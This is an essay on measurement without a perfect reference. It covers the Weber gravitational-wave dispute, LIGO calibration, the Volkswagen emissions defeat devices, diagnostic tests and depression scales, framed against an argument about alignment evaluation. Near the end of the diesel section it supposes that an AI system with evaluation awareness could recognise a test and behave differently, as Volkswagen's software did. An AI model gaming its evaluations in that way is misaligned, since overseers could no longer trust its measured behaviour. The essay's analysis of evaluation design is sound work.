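The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists involved, argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that six failures against Weber's one success were not decisive, because Weber could always say that the other groups had built poor detectors. Weber did criticize all six, according to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar slides on the book. Some of Weber's own critics also found fault with five of them.

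Collins argues that physicists can tell a detector is good only if it gives the right result. The right result depends on whether detectable gravitational waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists have to build a good detector to find that out.

Collins called this the experimenters' regress. The gold-standard regress goes from each standard to a better one, whereas this one circles between the detector and its result. It arises only when the right outcome is itself in dispute. Collins contrasted gravitational waves with a type of laser that other laboratories had trouble copying. The people building the laser could at least see whether it worked, so they did not need to argue about who had built it properly.

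If no result could show whose detector was better, physicists must have decided some other way. In the interviews, they mentioned reputation, style of presentation, the size of a scientist's university and even nationality. Collins inferred that no scientific criteria could settle the question. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, since people may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

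### A fake wave to test the detector

One way out of the circle is to give the detector a signal of known size and see whether it responds. Levine and Garwin, at IBM, did this with a metal plate near the end of their bar. An alternating voltage on the plate pulled on the bar at its resonant frequency. They could calculate the energy of each pulse from the plate's size, its distance from the bar, the voltage and the bar's mass, without relying on the detector's reading. They introduced 100 pulses at random times, and their usual computer program found 98 of them without being given the times. In 27 days of observation in December 1973, the same program found only one pulse well above the noise.

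The fake pulse is a surrogate signal, a known input that stands in for the unknown one. (Researchers who plant flaws in AI systems to test their evaluations also use surrogates.) Weber's critics persuaded him to calibrate his detector with such pulses, but neither he nor the critics who tried his method of analysis could detect them.

Much of the difference came from the analysis. The IBM program subtracted the vibration already in the bar, so its response depended only on the new pulse. Weber preferred a nonlinear algorithm, though he admitted that the linear kind his critics used was better at finding short pulses. Because his own algorithm found more events in his data, he concluded that real gravitational waves were not short pulses. He was using his disputed detections to decide which signals made a fair test of the detector, which is the circular reasoning Collins described.

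Weber's critics answered by running his algorithm on their own data, and they still found nothing. The experimenter Ronald Drever searched specifically for longer pulses and found none. Weber had explained his algorithm's success by saying that one large disturbance could cross the threshold several times and so produce several coincidences. Levine replied that this would multiply the noise as much as the signal.

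A more basic objection was that an electrostatic pulse pulls on one end of the bar, while a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One researcher thought this mattered enough to build a different surrogate, a small rotating bar whose gravity would pull on the detector. Collins notes that Weber could have rejected this as well, because a weight spinning nearby acts through ordinary gravitational attraction and emits no detectable wave. But Weber accepted the electrostatic test, and Collins thinks he could have resisted his critics for longer if he had refused it.

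After a short pulse, whether electrostatic or gravitational, the bar keeps ringing at its own frequency, and the crystals pick up the motion of its end. The electrostatic test checks the crystals, the amplifier and the computer program, but not how strongly a wave shakes the bar, which physicists had to take from theory. If the theory was wrong and waves shook aluminium bars ten times harder than expected, they would have shaken the critics' bars ten times harder too. As in the kilogram comparison, an error common to both sides cancels out, so the electrostatic pulse doesn't have to match a wave exactly to show which of two similar bars is more sensitive.

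To get around this, Weber suggested that his bar might be in an unusually sensitive state, with energy stored in the metal that a passing wave could release. According to Franklin, Drever's group tested the idea by feeding their detector pulses too weak to register, to see whether stored energy would amplify them. None became detectable in two months. A defender of Weber could reply that only real waves release the energy, but would then have to explain why they did so in Weber's bars and not in the detector that two other physicists, Kafka and Schnupp, had made as similar to Weber's as they could.

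### Was it a reasonable judgement?

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, became Collins's main opponent. He makes his case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, so the entry is not a neutral account. He argues that the physicists made a reasoned judgement, even though they had no formal rule for how many errors should lead them to reject a claim. Calibration was one part of the evidence. Weber's critics had also exchanged data and programs and confirmed each other's results. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his detectors, and he had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart.

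The four-hour mistake is more damaging than a failed calibration. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second, so it can't produce a coincidence between records made hours apart. Physicists could therefore know that the right answer was no excess, without knowing whether gravitational waves exist or what they look like. Weber's method still produced an excess. Garwin and Levine deliberately ran a similar check, which also didn't need a surrogate that resembled a wave. Their computer simulation showed that adjusting the threshold to get the largest result, as critics had accused Weber of doing, could produce a positive signal.

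Collins replied that Franklin had misread him, and that he had never said Weber's critics were irrational or replication was impossible. He had argued that the calibration could not settle anything until people accepted it, and that they could have judged it differently. In a passage Feiten quotes, he says that calibration works "by controlling interpretative freedom". Once everyone agrees that a test pulse is a fair substitute for a gravitational wave, Weber has fewer grounds for objecting.

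The way the dispute ended gives Collins some support. By his account, most experimenters hedged at first, since a null result might mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter lacked skill. Collins says that Richard Garwin published the first unambiguous rejection and others followed. A member of one group told him that an ordinary paper reporting that they had found nothing "would have just sunk without trace". By 1975 there was a consensus against Weber. When he published a defence in 1976, showing an excess of coincidences at a range of thresholds, nobody bothered to answer it. In 1977 he added that he had stopped taking part in the data analysis in 1972, and that test signals slipped into his data would be found. Franklin found seven citations of the two papers in the next few years, none very positive.

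The physicists stopped listening before they had answered everything, but they may have had good reasons by then. Collins shows that Weber could have maintained his claim by rejecting the surrogate signal used for calibration. He would still have had to account for the programming error and the coincidences he found between signals recorded four hours apart. Franklin's conclusion that the critics were far more credible seems right, even if the calibration was open to dispute.

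Franklin's position also has a weakness, because he wants calibration to be independent of the result it supports. Slobodan Perović (2017) found that the two are hard to separate at the Large Hadron Collider. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, physicists there first check that the detectors reproduce well-known results, which is the independent calibration Franklin has in mind. But they keep calibrating while they take data, and the calibrations gradually become part of the measurement. For example, they use collisions that produce top quarks both to correct the detector's energy readings and to measure the top quark's mass. Perović concluded that defenders of experiment should stop insisting on strict independence. He didn't think this made the regress more convincing, because Collins's picture of one detector and one result is too simple for an experiment with so many overlapping checks.

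The philosopher Nora Boyd (2021) is stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes her as saying that calibration was supposed to break the regress because people could judge an instrument by "something other than success at its principal aim". If scientists only check that their models and instruments fit together, as Tal's account of calibration allows, she thinks their reasoning is circular again. Weber's critics met her condition. The IBM detector's main purpose was to find gravitational waves, and its makers judged it by whether it found pulses they had injected themselves. The surrogate doesn't have to be a standard calibration signal. *Calibrating Chromatography* (2022) describes how the botanist Mikhail Tswett showed that a new way of separating plant pigments was reliable by appealing to facts about materials that chemists on all sides already accepted.

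### LIGO's calibration

The first gravitational wave that physicists generally accept as detected reached the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory, on 14 September 2015. Each detector has two arms four kilometres long with mirrors at the ends, and laser light is used to measure the difference between the arms' lengths. A typical strong wave changes this difference by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, which is one part in 10²¹ of an arm's length and hundreds of times smaller than a proton.

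LIGO's surrogate for a wave is light. Light that bounces off a mirror pushes it very slightly, so engineers shine an auxiliary laser on one of the mirrors and vary its power. Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Introduction to Calibration of LIGO detectors*, gives the size of the movement as

x = 2P cos θ / (Mω²c),

where P is the varying part of the laser power, θ the angle at which the light hits the mirror, M the mirror's mass, ω how fast the power varies (in radians per second) and c the speed of light. One watt hitting a 40-kilogram mirror head-on and varying a hundred times a second moves it about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres. Every quantity on the right can be measured without any assumption about gravitational waves.

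The hardest part is measuring the laser power, for which LIGO uses a chain of calibrated sensors. The sensor at the top of the observatory's chain is called the Gold Standard. The chain determines the mirror's movement to within 0.29 per cent at one site and 0.15 per cent at the other. Turning the detector's output into a measurement of a wave adds more error, partly because a control system constantly moves the mirrors to hold them in position, and analysts have to work out what the wave would have done without it. The overall systematic error is about 2 per cent at the frequencies where LIGO is most sensitive.

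Bhattacharjee reports an unexplained calibration error in the power sensors at the ends of both arms. The two sensors seem to change together, perhaps with temperature, and comparing one arm with the other can't reveal an error that they share. She suggests adding a different kind of calibrator, which uses the gravity of a rotating mass to pull on the mirror, and says it would help even if it were uncalibrated. Virgo, the European detector near Pisa, already uses one. This kind of calibrator is a refined version of the rotating bar from the dispute over Weber's detectors.

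Collins's objection still applies in principle. The laser pushes a mirror, whereas a wave stretches the space between mirrors, and physicists rely on general relativity when they treat the two as equivalent. But they now have evidence from outside the detectors, which Weber lacked. In August 2017 LIGO and Virgo recorded a wave from two colliding neutron stars, and a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays about two seconds later. Telescopes then found the fading light of the collision.

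### The blind injection of 2010

Even with a well-calibrated detector, the people analysing its data can fool themselves. In September 2010 a small team secretly moved the mirrors of LIGO and Virgo to imitate a wave from two merging stars or black holes. The analysts knew that such a blind injection was possible, but not whether or when it would happen. They noticed the signal, spent months checking it and drafted a paper announcing a discovery before learning in March 2011 that the signal was fake.

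The exercise showed that the software and the people could find a faint signal in real noise and recognise it as worth announcing. It tested every step from the mirrors to the draft paper, including the analysts' arguments over whether the evidence was good enough. None of the analysts knew the answer, so they could not lower a threshold to make sure they found the signal.

The injection could not show that gravitational waves exist, or that a real wave would move the mirrors in the same way. The team took the signal's shape from the same theory that the analysts used in their search, so finding it was little evidence that the search could detect waves with a shape nobody had predicted. A single injection is also weak evidence of how often the search succeeds, because a search that missed half of all such signals would have had an even chance of passing. The 100 pulses at IBM gave a much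 better estimate of the detection rate, though they did not test how people would behave when they thought they had made a discovery.

### Why the waves' indifference matters

Physics also faces the problems raised by the gold-standard regress. For several years, physicists disagreed about gravitational waves, the detectors and the test of the detectors, all at once. So if alignment evaluation differs from physics, it must be for some reason beyond the fact that people can dispute its calibration.

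In Weber's case, physicists avoided the circle by testing detectors where they already knew what the result should be. A good detector should detect a pulse that its makers have put in, and should show no excess of coincidences between records made four hours apart. Physicists can know this without having a perfect detector or knowing whether real waves are arriving. Premise (1) of the regress argument, which says that checking a measure requires a standard already known to be closer to the target, therefore fails here too, even though nobody had yet observed the target.

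But the tests could support a conclusion about real waves only because the waves did not respond to the detectors. A wave arriving in December 1973 would have shaken the IBM bar whether or not Levine and Garwin had calibrated it. If waves could recognise and avoid a well-calibrated bar, Weber should have expected the six null results, and we could not infer how many waves the detector had missed from its finding 98 of 100 test pulses. Only the people could adapt to the measurement, so LIGO kept the injection secret from its analysts.

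## Diesel emissions: a measured object built to recognise its test

Unlike gravitational waves, the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from the 2009 model year responded to being measured. Their software recognised the official emissions test and made the exhaust cleaner during the test. But the exhaust still contained a definite amount of pollutant, so the case shows how much trouble adaptation causes when there is still a physical quantity to measure.

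The pollutant was nitrogen oxides, or NOx, a group of gases that contribute to smog. To sell a model in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that its emissions meet a legal limit in a laboratory test. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. The main schedule takes about half an hour and is the same for every car, which makes the results comparable but the test easy to recognise. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on the clues the software used, which included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test.

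### An accurate instrument in an unrepresentative test

The laboratory's instruments worked properly. An instrument is accurate if its reading is close to the amount of NOx in the exhaust that reaches it, while a test is representative if that exhaust resembles what the car emits in ordinary driving. Traceability can support only a claim of accuracy. With a perfect analyser, the laboratory would have measured the clean exhaust more accurately but learned no more about the car's emissions in ordinary driving.

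An error budget would not have helped either. It covers errors in measuring the exhaust on the rollers, such as analyser drift or uncertainty about exhaust flow, and a car behaving differently on the road is not one of those errors.

### The West Virginia road tests

The evidence came from a small project at West Virginia University. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know what European-style diesel cars emitted on American roads. The award for the project was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

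In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, labelled A, B and C. Two were rented and one came from a private owner. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that A and B, the two with high emissions, were Volkswagens. Both had the same two-litre engine, but car A caught NOx in a trap, while car B injected a urea solution that helps a catalyst break it down. Car C was heavier, had a three-litre engine and also used urea.

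The team put a portable analyser in each car and drove it on up to five routes in California. Two of the cars also went on the rollers at the state regulator's laboratory. The legal limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre, and these were the averages:

| NOx, grams per kilometre | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, main schedule | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
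| City, Los Angeles | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| City, San Diego | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

According to the report, car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, and car B emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Car C was close to the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The team also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, and it averaged six times the limit. But it was below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on, so a test done only there would have found nothing wrong.

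The portable analyser was less accurate than the laboratory's equipment, so a sceptic could suspect it. The team had checked it against gas mixtures of known concentration, much as the IBM physicists checked their bar with pulses of known energy. They also ran it alongside the laboratory's instruments while car B was on the rollers. The laboratory's instruments measured 0.018 grams per kilometre and the portable analyser measured 0.015, a difference of just under a fifth. The analyser had under-recorded some short spikes in emissions, an error that makes a car look cleaner than it is.

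This comparison also tests the car directly. The Los Angeles city route was nearly the same as the one from which regulators had developed the laboratory schedule. With the same analyser and the same batch of fuel, car B emitted 0.015 grams per kilometre on the rollers and 0.809 on the road, over fifty times as much. An analyser error of a fifth could not explain that difference. Traffic made the road trip slower, but the car began it warm, while the laboratory schedule included a cold start, when emissions are usually highest.

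The measurements could not show why the cars behaved this way. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the catalyst was too small, or that the cars deliberately injected less urea so that owners would refill the tank less often. They treated the good laboratory results as "further confirmation" that the two cars had no malfunction, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles they had driven.

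Sixteen months later, on 18 September 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board alleged that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented the emissions standards (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). Such software is a "defeat device" under American law. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, reports that Volkswagen had admitted installing it in nearly half a million vehicles, and that their uncontrolled emissions were 10 to 40 times the standard. The EPA also told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing (Fleet Maintenance, *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*).

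### On-road testing in Europe

European regulators moved part of the official test onto the road. They had begun before the Volkswagen notice, because researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found diesel cars emitting on average four to seven times the NOx limit on certain routes. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide to the rules, dates the first vote on an on-road procedure to May 2015. At first manufacturers only had to report the results, but from September 2017 new models also had to stay below a limit on the road.

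In this test, a car carries a portable analyser through city, country and motorway driving. Regulators multiply the laboratory limit by a conformity factor, which allows for the extra measurement error of the portable equipment. The laboratory limit for a diesel car is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, so with a factor of 1.10 the car passes if the road test gives no more than 88. The allowance keeps a car exactly at the limit from failing when the analyser reads a little high, but if the analyser reads 10 per cent low, a car emitting almost 98 milligrams can pass.

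The first factor was 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams. The final factor planned at the time was 1.5, and regulators described its extra 0.5 as the margin for the equipment. Measurement error therefore accounted for less than half of the first factor's excess over 1, and the rest was in effect a grace period for manufacturers. The Commission then lowered the final factor to 1.43.

ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) gives the next reduction, to 1.10. According to the UK government (2023), this applied to new types from September 2023 and to all new vehicles a year later. The value is still 1.10, and the German motoring club ADAC (2025) explains that Euro 7, the next set of European standards, leaves it unchanged.

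Better instruments don't explain the whole reduction in the factor from 1.43 to 1.10. DieselNet reports that the Joint Research Centre's 2021 assessment supported a margin of 0.23, more than twice the 0.10 that the Commission adopted. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) cites the centre's reviews as grounds for lowering the margin, but says that the way the test result is calculated should change at the same time.

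Like the consensus value of the kilogram, the conformity factor is partly negotiated. The European Parliament wanted to abolish it by the end of September 2022, while the Council, which represents the member states, said that portable equipment was still too inaccurate. But they disagreed over tens of milligrams per kilometre, and Car A had emitted about 600 to 1,500, so it would have failed under any of these factors.

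### Whether the gaming has stopped

DieselNet credits on-road testing with forcing manufacturers to fit more robust controls, and says that compliance has greatly increased "under most operating conditions". This is good evidence of improvement, though the judgement is general and gives no failure rate. A valid on-road test trip must also stay within set ranges for altitude gain and how hard the driver accelerates, so a manufacturer could still tune a car to be clean only within those ranges.

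In the most recent large court case, decided on 10 July 2026, the High Court in London ruled on 20 older sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. Roughly 1.6 million claims depend on the case, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026). The claimants argued that a car's emissions should barely differ between the test and the road. The judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected this argument. Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026) reports her view that a defeat device must have the "intentional and/or impermissible purpose" of making the emissions controls work differently when it detects the test.

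She rejected most of the allegations but ruled against a coolant temperature device in some Mercedes cars and a combustion mode in some Peugeot-Citroën vehicles. The claimants' lawyers said her definition was much narrower than the one used elsewhere in Europe, and appeals are likely. Jervis adds in *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0* that many more of the devices would have been unlawful under a different definition.

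The ruling can't show whether gaming has stopped, because the sample cars date from 2012 to 2017 and manufacturers designed most of them before the on-road limit applied. The judge's definition of a defeat device depends on purpose, which an exhaust analyser can't measure. The two sides could therefore agree on how many milligrams of NOx a car emitted in the laboratory and on the road and still disagree about whether it had a defeat device.

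### Why the checking could end

Premise (3) of the regress argument, that optimization finds the gaps between a proxy and its target, held for the Volkswagens. The laboratory result was a proxy for emissions in ordinary driving, and the company's engineers exploited the difference. Car C had also passed the official test, but its emissions were close to the limit on three of its four routes, which suggests that the word "any" in the premise is still too strong.

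Premise (2) was also true, since the portable analyser was an imperfect proxy. A *less* accurate instrument still ended the regress. A defender of premise (1) could reply that the road test was closer to the target than the laboratory test, as the premise requires. That's true, but nobody needed a third test to find this out, because the target was what the cars emitted in ordinary driving, and the researchers were measuring ordinary driving. They still had to ask whether three cars and five routes were typical, but they could reduce that uncertainty by driving more cars on more roads.

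The weak conclusion, that nobody can know a measure will keep tracking its target under optimization, fits the diesel case better. It held for the laboratory test, and manufacturers now optimize against the road test too. The road test is harder to exploit because it covers much of ordinary driving, so the easiest way to pass may be to build a car that is clean on the road, much as with the professor's well-made exam.

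The researchers' success depended on four conditions, one of which was that everyone agreed on the quantity being measured. Volkswagen could not argue that a gram of NOx on a Los Angeles street differed from a gram in the laboratory.

The instrument was also independent of the company. Euro 7 gives up some of this independence for wider coverage. It requires cars to monitor their own emissions, and under European Commission (2025) rules the monitor should report an error if emissions reach about 2.5 times the limit. Both Volkswagens exceeded that level on every route in the table. But the manufacturer designs the monitor, so someone still has to check it with outside equipment.

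The third condition was that the researchers could test cars in ordinary use without asking the manufacturer. They could rent a car, buy fuel at a truck stop and drive into the hills. The later stages of the Euro 6e rules make independent checks easier by requiring cars to signal when they switch to an auxiliary emissions strategy. Manufacturers must also supply documents that help outside testers tell a declared strategy from a possible defeat device.

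Finally, the adversary in this case, the car's software, could not adapt on its own after the car was sold. Volkswagen's engineers had adapted it to the official test, and it could not detect that a university had devised another one or change its behaviour after the first trip. A manufacturer can alter a car later, as Mercedes did when an update in December 2015 removed the coolant temperature device, but it first has to learn what the new test is. An AI system with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, might notice an unfamiliar test without an update from its developer.

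## Medical tests and symptom scales with no perfect reference

Volkswagen's cars emitted a definite amount of pollutant, which engineers had programmed them to hide. Medicine usually has the opposite problem. Tuberculosis bacteria do not behave differently during a test, but doctors may have no reliable way to tell who is infected. For depression, doctors have not even agreed on a physical quantity to measure.

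### Judging a new test by a flawed one

Tuberculosis usually affects the lungs, but it can also affect the lymph nodes. The traditional test is culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria from a sample. A newer test, Xpert MTB/RIF, detects the bacteria's DNA. To judge the new test, researchers need its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative. Calculating these figures requires knowing who is infected, and researchers often treat the culture result as the truth.

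Lymph node samples contain few bacteria, so culture misses some infections. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are infected, and that culture detects 160 of them with no false positives. A new test has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and its errors are independent of culture's. It detects 144 of the 160 infections that culture found, which gives the correct sensitivity. It is also positive for 52 of the 840 patients whose culture was negative, including 36 with infections that culture missed and 16 who are not infected. A researcher who trusts culture will count all 52 as false positives and report a specificity of 93.8 per cent. Even a perfect test would appear to give 40 false positives, because it would detect all 40 infections that culture missed.

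Researchers can instead combine several tests into a composite reference, which may catch more infections but may also label some healthy people as infected. *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Xpert MTB/RIF Assay for Lymph Node Tuberculosis* points out that when the new test correctly gives these people a negative result, it appears to have missed an infection. If a composite found all 200 infections and wrongly added 20 healthy people, a test that detected 180 of the infections and was negative for the 20 healthy people would have an apparent sensitivity of 82 per cent instead of 90. The review recommends comparing the new test with both references to get a more credible range.

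A flawed reference can also make a test look better than it is. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the effect depends on whether the two tests tend to make the same mistakes on the same patients. If the new test missed exactly the 40 infections that culture missed, its sensitivity would appear to be 100 per cent but would actually be 80 per cent.

If researchers know how accurate the reference is, they can correct for its errors. Sherwin (2022) derives formulas for this in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. In the example, culture finds 80 per cent of infections and gives no false positives, so 160 positive cultures imply 160/0.8 = 200 infections. But someone must first have measured the 80 per cent. According to *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, such figures come from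 earlier validation studies, among other sources. Those studies needed a reference too, which looks very much like the regress.

### The Hui–Walter method

In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without treating either as the truth. Researchers give both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of infection. Here are some invented results for 1,000 patients at a clinic and 1,000 people in the nearby town:

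| Result | Clinic | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 365 | 81 |
| Only test 1 positive | 85 | 89 |
| Only test 2 positive | 135 | 99 |
| Both tests negative | 415 | 731 |

Each column adds up to 1,000, so the first three counts determine the fourth. That leaves six independent counts. There are also six unknowns: the prevalence of infection in each population, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

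The method is a latent class model, which treats infection as a hidden fact that affects the test results. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the probability that both tests are positive as

Se₁Se₂p + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − p),

where p is the prevalence, Se a test's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The first term covers infected people whom both tests detect, and the second covers uninfected people for whom both raise a false alarm. Similar formulas hold for the other three results.

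In this example we can solve the equations by hand. Test 1 is positive for 45 per cent of people at the clinic and 17 per cent in the town, a difference of 0.28. The figures for test 2 are 50 and 18 per cent, a difference of 0.32. These differences arise only because more people at the clinic are infected, so each equals D × J. Here D is the difference in prevalence, and J = Se + Sp − 1 is the test's probability of being positive for an infected person minus its probability of being positive for an uninfected person.

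Next, look at how often the tests agree. If their results were unrelated, both would be positive for 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5 per cent of the clinic's patients. The actual figure is 36.5 per cent, an excess of 0.14. In the town the excess is 0.0504. The formula implies that this excess equals p(1 − p)J₁J₂. Dividing both figures by 0.28 × 0.32, which equals D²J₁J₂, removes the Js:

- clinic: p(1 − p)/D² = 1.5625
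- town: p(1 − p)/D² = 0.5625

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 − the sum of the two prevalences)/D = 1. Since D is the clinic's prevalence minus the town's, the clinic's prevalence is 50 per cent. Then D² = 0.25/1.5625 = 0.16, so D is 0.4 and the town's prevalence is 10 per cent. J is then 0.7 for test 1 and 0.8 for test 2. The false alarm rate is the share of positive results minus p × J, and it equals 10 per cent for both tests. Both specificities are therefore 90 per cent, and the sensitivities are 80 per cent for test 1 and 90 per cent for test 2.

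D could also be −0.4, in which case 90 per cent of the town would be infected and both tests would do worse than chance. The counts can't rule this out, so researchers have to assume that the tests do better than chance. But they don't need to know which test is better, or have a third that is better than both. Premise (1) of the regress argument, in its strict form, is false here as well.

### When the tests share errors

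One of the method's three assumptions is that the two prevalences differ. If they are equal, D is zero and the second population adds no information. This assumption can fail in practice. *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test* describes a study of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, in African livestock. The researchers had planned to use live animals and animals at slaughterhouses as their two populations, but prevalence was similar in both, so they combined them and relied partly on prior estimates of one test's accuracy.

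Another assumption is that each test is equally accurate in both populations. This is false if the clinic's patients have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

The remaining assumption is that the tests make independent errors. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that, under this assumption, if you already know whether an animal is infected, one test's result doesn't help you predict the other's. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons why the assumption fails. Tests may detect the same substance in the body, or they may all find severe cases more easily than mild ones.

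Suppose the prevalences and the accuracy of each test are as before, but the tests tend to miss the same people. If their errors were independent, both would miss 2 per cent of infected people. Now both miss 6 per cent. The clinic's counts, in the order of the table, become 385, 65, 115 and 435, and the town's become 85, 85, 95 and 735. The same calculation then gives these results:

| | True value | Hui–Walter estimate |
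|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of test 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Sensitivity of test 2 | 90% | 95.7% |
| Prevalence at the clinic | 50% | 46.7% |
| Prevalence in the town | 10% | 9.3% |

The estimate makes both tests look better than they are and leaves out 33 infected patients at the clinic. Testing more people would not help. The wrong answer also fits the counts perfectly, because the method needs all six counts to solve for six unknowns and has none left to check the result. The error would be obvious only in a more extreme case, such as if test 1 missed everyone that test 2 missed. The method would then put the sensitivity of test 2 at an impossible 101 per cent.

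Adding more tests can supply the missing check. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, Hui and Walter showed that R tests require at least R/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, so three tests need only one. Three tests in two populations give 14 independent counts for eight unknowns, and researchers may be able to use the spare counts to detect a wrong model.

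Even then, analysts need to know something about how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* reports a study that used four tests for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Two of the tests looked for antibodies, so the researchers added terms to the model for errors these two might share. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* warns that the estimates always depend partly on the choice of model.

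The Hui–Walter method therefore replaces a perfect reference with assumptions about how the tests go wrong. These assumptions may be false, but researchers can investigate them without a better test for the infection, for example by finding out which molecule each test detects or whether it misses mild cases.

### What a depression score refers to

Lymph node tuberculosis is at least a definite condition, since the bacteria are either in the node or not. Nobody has found anything comparable for depression. Doctors diagnose it from what patients say and do, and researchers usually assess its severity with questionnaires.

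The widely used PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. Two patients can both score 12 with no symptom in common, one because of poor sleep, tiredness, a changed appetite and trouble concentrating, and the other because of low mood, loss of interest, a sense of failure and thoughts of death.

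In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed construct validity as a way to validate tests that have no accepted standard for comparison. A construct is a theoretical attribute such as intelligence or depression. Researchers check whether test scores match what their theory of the construct predicts. For example, depression scores should be higher among psychiatric patients than in the general population, fall as patients recover and show little correlation with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, either the scale or the theory needs revision. Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, compares this to how thermometers and the theory of temperature improved each other.

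The resemblance is limited, because a prediction that scores will be higher among psychiatric patients is much easier to satisfy than a prediction of a boiling point. A scale that really measured general unhappiness would satisfy it too. Luchetti acknowledges that theories of construct validity allow different interpretations of a test result.

Denny Borsboom and colleagues offered a realist alternative in 2004, defining a test as valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer clearly qualifies. A depression scale might not, because psychological concepts may describe clusters or networks of things rather than single attributes. Poor sleep might make a person tired, and tiredness might make it hard to concentrate, without any separate quantity of depression causing all three. The total score would then summarise symptoms much as a stock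 market index summarises share prices. This definition is clearer than Cronbach and Meehl's, but researchers still need the kind of evidence that pair described to find out whether a scale meets it.

Some of that evidence can come from outcomes such as sick leave and hospital admissions, which are recorded without a mood questionnaire. If people with high scores later have more of both, the scores must reflect something beyond the way people answer questions. That something need not be depression, though. A cancer patient who has exhaustion, poor sleep and no appetite nearly every day will score at least 9 on the PHQ-9, and is also likely to take sick leave.

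### Uher's critique

Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, argues that psychological questionnaires do not measure anything in the proper sense. She sets two criteria for measurement: there must be good reason to attribute the result to the property in question and nothing else, and everyone must be able to tell what quantity the number stands for. The weight of a bag of apples meets both, because the apples act on the scale and its reading is traceable to the kilogram. The price of the apples is useful too, but it also depends on the market and the currency. In her view, questionnaire scores are more like prices, since they have no unit and get their meaning only from comparison with other people's scores.

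Psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological tests, has elaborate models of how answers relate to one another. But according to Uher, it lacks a traceable connection between an answer and whatever the person was thinking about, so it has no real counterpart to calibration. Two people who tick the same box may in effect be answering different questions. When Uher asked 112 people how they understood "tends to find fault with others", an item from a personality questionnaire, some had condescending people in mind, while others thought of picky people or honest perfectionists. On average each person considered two meanings, and nobody considered all of them.

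The same person may also read a question differently later. Uher cites clinical research on response shifts, which are changes in patients' self-ratings that changes in their health do not fully explain. A patient who learns in therapy to notice low moods, for instance, might report more of them without getting worse. Comparing scores before and after treatment then has the same problem as a Hui–Walter study in which a test is more accurate in one population than in the other.

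Her strongest evidence concerns agreement between questions. When researchers used software to compare the wording of items on popular rating scales, similarity of meaning explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance usually found in people's ratings. Two questionnaires may therefore agree because they use similar words, just as two antibody tests may agree because they detect the same thing, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one measures what its name suggests. The finding does not show that ratings reflect only vocabulary, because "sad" and "hopeless" may be close in meaning partly because people often feel both at once.

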